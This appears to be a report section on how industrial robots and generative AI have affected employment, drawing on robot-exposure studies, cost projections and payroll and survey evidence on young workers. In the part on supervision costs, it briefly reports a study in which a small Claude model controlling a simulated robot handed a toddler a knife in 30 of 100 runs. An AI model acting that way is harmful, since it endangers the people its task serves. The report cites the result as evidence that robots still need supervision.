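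Economists who emphasise demand and remaining tasks expect exposure to affect occupations differently, and they may still be right. They could test this by adding their estimates of demand, or of how concentrated the exposure is, to the regression. If they are right, this should improve predictions for occupations that the researchers left out when fitting the model.

A fair test of exposure scores would track hiring, job losses and pay separately, by age and detailed occupation, because no single outcome captures all the harm. Claims for unemployment benefits, for example, usually leave out young people who never found a first job.

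## What robots have replaced and can replace in physical work

Industrial robots have been in use long enough for researchers to study what happened to the workers around them. Most of this research uses counts from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that has recorded robots by country and industry since 1993. The federation defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that moves in at least three axes and can do more than one task. This definition includes welding arms but excludes conveyor belts and looms.

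### Robots and jobs in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it started with:

$$\text{Exposure}_c=\sum_i \ell_{c,i}\left(\frac{\Delta R_i}{L_i}-g_i\frac{R_i}{L_i}\right)$$

Here $\ell_{c,i}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in area $c$, $R_i$ is the industry's initial number of robots, $\Delta R_i$ is the increase and $L_i$ is its initial workforce in thousands. The last term subtracts the robots the industry would have added if its robot stock had grown only as fast as its output, at rate $g_i$. Suppose a fifth of a town's workers make cars, carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers beyond what output growth required, and no other industry adds any. The town's exposure is 0.2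 × 10, or 2 robots per thousand workers.

American firms may have bought robots because of something else happening in their industry, such as a shortage of workers. To avoid mistaking the effects of such changes for the effects of robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in five European countries that were ahead of the United States.

For each extra robot per thousand workers, an area's employment-to-population ratio fell by about 0.39 percentage points and its wages by about 0.77%, relative to less exposed areas. In the example town, the ratio would therefore fall by about 0.8 points and wages by about 1.5%. The estimated national effects were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because people elsewhere gain from the cheaper goods. The national estimate equals about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or roughly 400,000 jobs in all.

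The losses were largest in routine manual occupations in and around factories, including assemblers, machinists, welders and material handlers. The areas that later became most exposed to robots had not been doing worse before 1990. A fair test of exposure scores needs this kind of check on earlier trends. Carmakers owned more than a third of the robots, so the results depend heavily on what happened in car-making areas.

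### Seventeen countries, Germany and Japan

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They predicted robot use partly from the share of each industry's 1980 working hours spent in occupations that robots could later replace. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity and lowered output prices. Graetz and Michaels found that robots did not significantly reduce total employment but did reduce low-skilled workers' share of it.

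Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used German administrative records from 1994 to 2014 and a measure of local exposure much like the American one. Manufacturing employment fell in exposed areas, but new service jobs fully offset the loss. An earlier 2017 version of the study estimated the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or about 275,000 jobs in total, which was 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period.

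Few of those jobs disappeared through layoffs. Workers already at exposed firms became more likely to stay with their employer, often doing different tasks, while firms hired fewer young people. Staying didn't protect everyone's pay, since the 2017 version found lower earnings among machine operators and higher earnings among managers. Young people in exposed areas also shifted from vocational training towards university.

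In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) used changes in robot prices to study automation in Japan from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots. This encouraged carmakers, which do a lot of welding, to automate faster than electronics firms, which do a lot of assembly. The researchers found that cheaper robots increased both robot use and employment, with one extra robot per thousand workers raising employment by about 2.2%.

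| Study | Comparison | Total employment | Who lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US local areas, 1990–2007 | Fell | Assemblers, machinists, welders, material handlers |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant change | Low-skilled workers, as a share of employment |
| Dauth and colleagues | German local areas, 1994–2014 | No net change | Manufacturing workers, mainly through fewer jobs for new entrants |
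| Adachi and colleagues | Japanese industries and local areas, 1978–2017 | Rose | The main results don't separate occupations |

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some compare firms, some compare industries and some compare towns. A firm that buys robots can grow by taking customers from competitors that don't, so a study of firms can find job gains even if the industry loses jobs. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that French manufacturers that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 expanded their workforces, but employment across their industries fell. A comparison of industries can miss job losses in the shops and services around a factory, which a comparison of towns would include.

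This can't explain everything, because the American, German and Japanese studies all looked at local areas. Demand is a likely reason for the Japanese result. Japanese carmakers and electronics firms sold to a growing world market for much of the period, so lower costs could bring in enough new orders to require more workers. These firms were probably above the break-even point in the elasticity formula, while many American factories were losing customers to imports. Germany also had strong exports, and its works councils gave employees a say in how firms reorganised. No one has directly tested either explanation across the three countries.

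The studies agree more about which workers are vulnerable. Those that separated workers by skill or occupation found that robots shifted work away from production workers and people with less education. Total employment depended on whether other work grew, but a 50-year-old welder who lost a job did not necessarily get one of the new service jobs.

The evidence on physical work that robots have replaced comes almost entirely from factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024, and more than half of that year's new robots went to China. Hardly any worked on building sites or hospital wards. For physical work outside factories, researchers have to rely on estimates of what robots could do.

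### Scoring robots by ability

Sartor and colleagues scored 774 occupations by how closely robotics relates to the abilities each one requires. They compiled 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over rough ground and sensing touch, from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. A language model then rated how strongly each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. They calculated the scores with the Felten formula, using robot capabilities in place of AI applications.

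Pile-driver operators ranked highest for exposure to robots, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. Heavy truck drivers ranked seventh. Airline pilots ranked fourteenth, even though robot exposure is generally linked to low pay. University teachers made up most of the lowest ranks, which also included telemarketers, who ranked highest for exposure to language models.

The next table gives average scores for some of the 22 job families. Zero is the average occupation, and the units are standard deviations.

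| Job family | Robot exposure | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and material moving (includes packers) | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners (includes nurses) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Office and administrative support (includes bookkeeping clerks) | −0.69 | 0.69 |
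| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |

The two measures rank the 22 occupational families in nearly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The comparison is limited to the 682 occupations whose official codes match in both indices. The matched computing jobs employ only 0.2 million people, so they cannot include the 1.7 million software developers. Adding developers probably wouldn't change this pattern, since the matched computing jobs are already at one extreme on both measures.

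A correlation this strong owes something to the arithmetic. Both indices average over the same 52 abilities, so an occupation that puts more weight on physical abilities automatically puts less on mental ones. Suppose robots score 0.8 on physical abilities and 0.3 on mental ones, while AI scores 0.2 and 0.9. If $p$ is the physical share of a job, then

$$\text{robot score}=0.3+0.5p,\qquad \text{AI score}=0.9-0.7p$$

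A packer with $p$ = 0.8 scores 0.70 for robots and 0.34 for AI. A developer with $p$ = 0.1 scores 0.35 for robots and 0.83 for AI, and a nurse with $p$ = 0.5 scores 0.55 on both. With these numbers, no job could score high on both or low on both. The real indices use 52 abilities instead of two, which leaves more room for exceptions, but jobs that score high on one still tend to score low on the other.

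Independent evidence supports the AI half of the ranking. Sartor and colleagues used worker ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues to estimate the share of each family's tasks that language models complete well enough to use without edits. The share ranged from 12% in construction to 52% in computing, and the families ranked in nearly the same order as on the AI index. There is no similar check on the robot half, because nobody has had robots attempt thousands of O\*NET tasks and asked workers to rate the results.

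Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. It leaves out what today's robots can do, what they cost and whether the law allows them. It also treats capabilities as separable, although a robot fixing a leaking pipe must be able to reach the pipe, see the fault and handle the tool at once. A high score for construction therefore means that building work uses the abilities robotics researchers are trying to reproduce, but it is weak evidence about whether builders will soon lose work.

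### Scoring robots by task and setting

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff took the opposite approach in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). They began with robots that people have already demonstrated and asked which O\*NET tasks those robots can perform, and how controlled the setting has to be. A Korean news article on the study, 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, describes the three kinds of setting:

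- places designed for robots, such as an assembly line;
- places with a fair amount of order, such as a warehouse;
- unpredictable places, such as a street.

Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time. Robots can do 74% of that work in at least some settings, which is 34% of all working time. About two-thirds of that 34% is possible only in spaces built for robots, according to *Physical AI*, an investor's research note (Palihapitiya, 2026). Robots could do the rest, around 11% of working time, without an employer first rebuilding the workplace.

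Robots and language models together could do or speed up tasks that take up about 80% of working time. The remaining tasks are either highly interpersonal or require physical skills that robots lack.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. 中村 (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese trade press article, that Claude did much of the rating and sometimes inferred that robots could do a task from a demonstration of similar work. The ranking of packers above nurses is probably more reliable than the 74%, as with the LLM judges that Lyu and Thompson tested. Sartor and colleagues found the same weakness when they checked their own model's ratings against a human survey.

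Anthropic also looked back over 50 years and found that wages and employment fell more in jobs with higher robot exposure than in other jobs. This agrees with the American results for factory workers and covers a longer period. But exposed workers are more likely to be men with less education, and imports and the decline of manufacturing also reduced demand for such workers, so the findings don't show how much of the difference robots caused.

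### Packers and drivers, nurses and repairers

Packing has the highest automation potential of the four running examples. Robots can do 97% of the work in packing and handling packaging materials, and 최 lists it among the few kinds of work where robots can already compete on cost. An employer can standardise the boxes, bring the goods to a fixed spot and fence off the machine. Dropping a parcel is also less serious than dropping a patient.

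Driving scores high for a different reason. City streets can't be tidied up, but a driverless car doesn't have to grip, lift or turn anything. It has to perceive its surroundings and control its own movement. Engineers have also spent well over a decade and a great deal of money on this one task, which millions of people do in much the same way. A delivery driver's job is harder to automate because it also involves carrying parcels, sometimes up stairs.

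Nurses and general repairers score low because today's robots can do little of their work, even in highly controlled settings. Nurses handle people, who move, feel pain and differ in shape. Repairers have to find out what is wrong before they can fix it, often in a cramped space. They also have to work wherever something has broken, and those places can't be rearranged for a robot the way a factory can.

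The two indices differ on repair. Sartor and colleagues' ability-based index gives installation and repair a score of 0.92, close to production work, because repairers need dexterity, strength and spatial perception. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's task-based index rates what robots have actually done, and robots have done few repairs. The task-based index is the better guide to the next few years for someone deciding whether to train as a mechanic, while the ability-based index better shows which jobs would change if robots became more dexterous.

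### What a robot costs

Most physical work that robots can do is still cheaper for a person to do. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks.

The estimate adds installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision to the price of the machine, and compares the annual total with the cost of employing people to do the same amount of work. In welding, for example, a robot with a camera can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating all of these tasks would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

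Anthropic assumes that robot costs continue to fall at their past rate of about 3% a year. The time needed for a fall of 70% is then

$$t=\frac{\ln 0.3}{\ln 0.97}\approx 40\text{ years}$$

| Fall in robot costs | Share of US work where robots are cheaper | Time needed at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Now |
| 20% | 0.8% | 7 years |
| 70% | 10% | 40 years |

The projection also holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. This makes it conservative in one respect, because employers compare the cost of a robot with the cost of a worker, and wages usually rise. If wages rose by 1% a year relative to other prices, the same 70% fall in relative cost would take about 30 years instead of 40. If jobs also changed, as they did when warehouses began to bring shelves to workers, it could take even less time.

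### Warehouses and roads

Amazon's warehouses are the largest test of robots outside manufacturing. The company announced its millionth robot in 2025. According to Palihapitiya, Amazon says its next-generation robotic warehouse needs 30% more people in maintenance and engineering roles. Those roles are a small part of the workforce. The New York Times reported in October 2025, based on internal documents, that the first such warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, had employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation. The documents also set out plans to avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027. Amazon said the documents reflected one team's view and not its overall hiring strategy.

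Both claims can be true, since the warehouse needs more technicians but fewer people overall. German factories similarly kept their existing workers and hired fewer new ones. If Amazon meets its targets by hiring fewer people as it grows and not replacing everyone who leaves, layoff counts won't include the lost jobs.

Driverless cars have spread more slowly than their early publicity suggested. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, first opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. By the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in five American metropolitan areas. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) lists driving passengers among the jobs that specialised robots already do. Waymo's service shows that a machine can do this task in real traffic, but it isn't yet evidence of a national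 fall in the number of taxi or truck drivers, which a service limited to certain cities could hardly have caused.

Humanoid robots are much further behind. Tesla began early production in October 2026 on a line designed to make a million a year. Palihapitiya calculates that such a line would take under three days to match worldwide 2025 sales of full-size humanoids, which implies sales of no more than about 8,000. Travis Kalanick, who runs a company that builds industrial machines, argues that humanoids suit small-scale tasks in places made for people, while industry needs machines designed for one job. Present evidence favours his view, since most of what robots can do today requires a space built for them.

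### Could faster progress overturn the projection?

A forecast that extends a 3% trend for 40 years is reliable only if the trend holds. Anthropic's own fastest scenario has costs falling up to four times faster and reaches the 10% mark around 2040. The table shows how much the date changes with the rate at which costs fall.

| Annual fall in robot costs | Years until costs are 70% lower |
|---|---|
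| 3% | 40 |
| 6% | 19 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 12% | 9 |

At a constant 12%, robots would reach that point in about 2035, so the 2040 date presumably allows time for progress to speed up. There is a partial precedent even for 10% a year. Graetz and Michaels reported that the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2005, which is roughly that rate, but their figure covers only the machine. Installation and supervision costs did not fall nearly as fast, which is probably one reason the full cost of robot work has fallen much more slowly.

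AI could make the most difference to those other costs. Sartor and colleagues cite research by Berger and Armstrong, who found that integrating a robot into a workplace is a major barrier compared with the cost of the hardware. If the machine, its upkeep and its electricity make up 40% of the cost, and installation, programming and supervision make up the other 60%, then even eliminating the whole 60% with AI would fall short of the 70% reduction. The remaining costs would have to fall by another 25%, which would take nine years at the old rate. Under this very generous assumption, robots would reach 10% of work in the mid-2030s.

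Some evidence suggests that programming robots, at least, is getting much cheaper. In August 2025, Anthropic staff who were not robotics experts tried to get a robot dog to perform a set of tasks, and the Claude model of the time could not connect to the robot without help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that a newer model, working alone, did everything the staff had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that general-purpose models have also begun to outperform specialised ones at controlling robot arms.

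Supervision will be harder to eliminate. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues had Claude models steer a simulated robot through everyday situations, one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The same models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe their actions in text. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real robots wouldn't fail this often. But a robot that needs someone watching it saves little labour. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, raised the share of household tasks its robot fully completed in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56% by training it on video of people. This is rapid progress, but a person would still have to finish the other 44%.

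The range of physical work robots can do has also grown slowly. Anthropic estimates that each year they became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, it would take 34 years to halve what remains, which includes most of what nurses and repairers do. A robot that handles irregular objects well would break this trend, but past predictions of when that will happen have been poor. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who expected one in every household by 2020.

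Customers may limit the use of robots in some places even when the machines are good and cheap. AZoRobotics' *People Want Robots in Warehouses and Factories, not Hospitals or Schools* (2026) reports this preference from a survey by Hexagon, a technology company. The places where people want robots are also where robots already work best.

Faster progress could therefore bring the 10% mark forward by decades, but probably not into the next few years. A tenth of American work is roughly the work of 16 million people, and packers and drivers would account for a much larger share of the automated work than of the workforce. If each robot did one person's work, a factory making a million robots a year would need 16 years to build enough of them.

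## What generative AI has done to employment in exposed occupations

Employers could start using LLMs as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so if LLMs replace workers, employment records since then should begin to show it. By mid-2026, researchers had found no large fall in total employment in the most exposed occupations. In several countries, however, employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations, and economists disagreed about how much of that decline was due to AI.

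### American payroll records

The most detailed figures come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers used the 2023 ratings to sort occupations into fifths by exposure, then compared how employment had changed since November 2022 for workers of different ages.

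Across all ages, exposure made little difference: employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

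In the least exposed occupations, men mostly do manual labour, and women mostly work in cleaning and healthcare. Among people starting their careers, then, employment has fallen in exposed socio-cognitive work and grown in much physical and in-person work. But older workers in the exposed occupations use the same kinds of skill and have mostly kept their jobs, so the skill group alone doesn't explain whose employment fell.

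An earlier version of the study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), put the relative decline at 16%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 19%, because it came from a regression that adjusted for anything affecting a whole firm's hiring, such as a drop in sales. Without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The researchers say the adjusted estimates still show a relative decline but have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

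The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Since 2022, workers of all ages have changed jobs less often. Young people also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed work than in work with little exposure.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure, though among people who stayed with one employer, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller rises. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so they may miss some of the adjustment. Pay may also be slow to change. Under Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise, AI could also be taking over easy tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay that cancel out in the average.

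A bigger problem is that ADP's clients may not represent the country, because the sample contains too many large firms and workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

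The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 7 points behind in the payroll data but moved 25 points ahead in the survey. A revision to the survey's population weights explains part of this difference. The decline is therefore well supported for young people in office-based industries, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

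### National surveys

Household surveys cover people whom payroll records miss, including the unemployed. For its study of observed exposure, Anthropic used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment rates between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no observed exposure. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The test could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group relative to the unexposed group, so it would easily have detected a doubling of the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but not a rise of half a point.

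Anthropic then looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Each month, about 2% started jobs in unexposed occupations, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for these occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The 14% fall is only just statistically significant, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. But it agrees with the payroll data on the age group affected and the role of hiring, and Anthropic found no such fall among workers over 25.

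The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, instead measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix had remained broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's June 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

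This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it reveals little about young workers because there are too few of them to change the totals much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among young workers in those occupations is 0.11 × 0.57 × 0.1, or about 0.6% of all employment in the sample.

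Over a longer period, employment has even grown faster in more exposed occupations. The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares average employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. The table shows the growth that Pew's fitted line gives for two levels of exposure.

| Pew's exposure score | Men | Women | Everyone |
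|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | −2.6% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | +9.3% |

The difference between men and women comes mainly from people without a bachelor's degree. Pew's comparison includes any growth between 2019 and ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether AI increased or reduced employment. It does show that exposed occupations as a group are not disappearing and that little of their employment growth has gone to women.

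In Canada, the evidence on young people is mixed. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a 2026 Statistics Canada study that found youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general hiring slump. But *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the Bank of Canada found job-finding rates in highly exposed and unexposed work had diverged sharply, while people left both kinds of job at similar rates. A general slump doesn't by itself explain that divergence.

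### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job, because some workers leave every year and employers may not replace them all. If $N_t$ is the number of young workers in year $t$, $s$ is the share who leave during a year and $H$ is the number hired, then

$$N_{t+1}=(1-s)\,N_t+H$$

Suppose a group of firms has 100 customer service workers aged 22 to 25. Each year, 30% quit, retrain or turn 26, and the firms hire 30 replacements, so the number stays at 100. If the firms cut hiring to 25 a year, the number falls to 95 after one year, 91.5 after two and 89 after three, an 11% fall without any layoffs. If nothing else changes, the number eventually settles at 25 / 0.3, or about 83.

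The people who would have been hired don't necessarily become unemployed. Some take jobs in less exposed occupations, and others stay in education or stop looking for work. Those who do become unemployed may be missing from the comparison, because the Current Population Survey records no occupation for graduates who have never worked.

An Irish government report also found that adjustments related to AI had come mainly from changes in hiring rather than from displacing existing workers, according to Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. German manufacturers had responded to robots in much the same way. By contrast, when mechanical switching replaced American telephone operators, existing workers suffered most, while the next generation found other jobs. LLMs have so far hurt people looking for their first job more than those already working in exposed occupations.

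However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. The decline in employment may also be spreading to slightly older workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘It’s not going away’* that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 3.8% among 22- to 25-year-olds and by 1.7% among 31- to 34-year-olds in the year to April 2026, but grew by 2% among 35- to 40-year-olds.

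### Which occupations lost young workers

The clearest cases are software development and customer service, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen substantially by September 2025, while employment of experienced workers remained stable or grew. Customer service may also be shrinking as a whole. Lorica cites figures showing call-centre employment well below its earlier trend in several countries. Employment of nursing aides, whose work has little exposure to LLMs, held steady or grew at all ages.

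These cases fit the general pattern, but exposure alone does not reliably predict whether an occupation will lose young workers. After ChatGPT's release, young workers' employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed fifth of occupations and in about 30% of the most exposed fifth.

How people use AI in an occupation may explain part of this difference. Using Anthropic's data, the revised payroll study compared occupations by how much people used Claude in total, how much they handed tasks over to it (automated use), and how much they used it for help. In occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 40. In occupations where people used Claude more for help, employment grew slightly faster among workers over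 40, with no clear difference for the youngest.

This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because a general slowdown wouldn't obviously affect the occupations where people hand tasks over to AI in particular. It isn't conclusive, because the occupations with the most automated use may share other features, and Claude itself classified the conversations.

The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have little tacit knowledge to add to the codified knowledge they learned while studying. A junior developer, for example, may know the programming language as well as anyone but not know why the company's payment system fails every January. Young workers' employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge,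 but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education, so it may reflect a weak market for graduates in general.

Generative AI affected freelancers earlier than employees. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied an online labour market and found that, after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed occupations such as writing got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Because clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, these platforms can show effects early, but they are a poor guide to what happens to staff writers, whose employers have to decide whether to end a permanent job.

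AI can also benefit an industry as a whole while harming some of its workers. The 2026 paper *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes a study by Johnston and Makridis that found higher average employment and total pay in more exposed sectors, but declines where AI could replace workers more directly.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Economists at Google have argued that higher interest rates explain the fall in young workers' employment. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and cutting back on new recruits is easier than cutting existing staff.

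Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes their estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The continued widening is persuasive. The adjustment is less so because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on a software company that depends on investors.

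Technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. A US tax change in 2022 made developers more expensive by stopping companies from deducting software development costs immediately. To check whether these events explain the results, the researchers removed technology firms and then computer occupations from the data. The gap was slightly smaller without technology firms and essentially unchanged without computer occupations. Over-hiring in technology may still explain some of the decline among young developers, but it can't explain the decline in other occupations.

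Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Working from home makes beginners harder to train, so employers may be less willing to hire them. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports supporting research by Lambert and Schindler. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, they found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment.

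Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce that analysis with payroll data and found that exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed occupations that people can rarely do from home, such as bookkeeping clerk, bank teller and receptionist. Remote work therefore can't be the whole explanation, but remote work and AI may reinforce each other, because a job done entirely on a screen is easier both to do from home and to hand to an LLM.

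The next table shows how these adjustments affect the payroll estimates. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
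| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education makes by far the largest difference. Students whose courses were disrupted by the pandemic may have been less prepared for work, or employers may have had more graduates than they needed. Either would hurt exposed occupations most, because they employ most of the graduates. But adjusting for education could also hide a real effect of AI, since LLMs are particularly good at the kind of knowledge degrees teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore give a range of 9 to 18 points. The data can't show which figure in that range is right, or whether AI caused all of the remaining gap.

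### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

The employment gap between young workers in exposed and unexposed occupations began changing well before LLMs were in common use. In the payroll data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office workers were more likely to keep their jobs during the pandemic. They had lost this lead by November 2022 and fell 17 points behind by June 2026.

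Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic should have stopped when the gap got back to its old level, but it continued for more than three years. However, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before the release (0.45 points a month) and 17 points in the 43 months after it (0.40 points a month). Extending the earlier trend in 2022 would have predicted a slightly larger fall than the one that occurred. The case that AI caused the later decline therefore depends on whether the earlier decline was a temporary correction that would have ended without AI.

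Weak hiring could also hurt young people in exposed jobs without any new technology. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by applying the same exposure ratings to earlier recessions. They used government records of employment by industry and calculated

$$D=\left(g_{Y,X}-g_{Y,N}\right)-\left(g_{O,X}-g_{O,N}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the change in the logarithm of employment, $Y$ and $O$ are workers aged 22–24 and 35–44, and $X$ and $N$ are exposed and other industries. The first bracket measures how far employment growth for young workers in exposed industries fell behind that for other young workers. Subtracting the same difference for older workers removes anything that affected both age groups equally.

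Between 2021–22 and late 2025, young workers' employment changed by −0.143 in exposed industries and 0.082 elsewhere. Older workers' employment changed by 0.023 in exposed industries and, working backwards from the total, by about 0.070 elsewhere. This gives

$$D=(-0.143-0.082)-(0.023-0.070)=-0.178$$

or a relative fall of about 16%. The figures for the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths were −0.168 and −0.193. A gap of this size between young and older workers can therefore appear without LLMs.

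In both earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers as well as young ones, but this time it appears to have held steady or grown for older workers. The recent gap is also larger than Meng and Chen usually found outside recessions, and it resembles the effect of a severe slump on young people, even though there has been no slump. Some economists, including Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, blame a labour market in which employers hire and fire few people. That could produce this pattern, because people who haven't yet found a job depend most on new openings.

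The Swedish study *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy. But it also reports that young workers are faring worse in exposed occupations while employment among older workers rises.

### Firms that adopted AI

A more direct way to separate AI from these other causes is to compare employers that use it with employers that don't. Denmark is well suited to this because researchers can link surveys about AI to official records of everyone's employment and pay.

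Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, office clerks, journalists and teachers. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day and reported large benefits.

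The researchers found the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where employers also provided their own chatbots and training. If AI were directly replacing young workers, their employment should have fallen more at workplaces that encouraged its use.

Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

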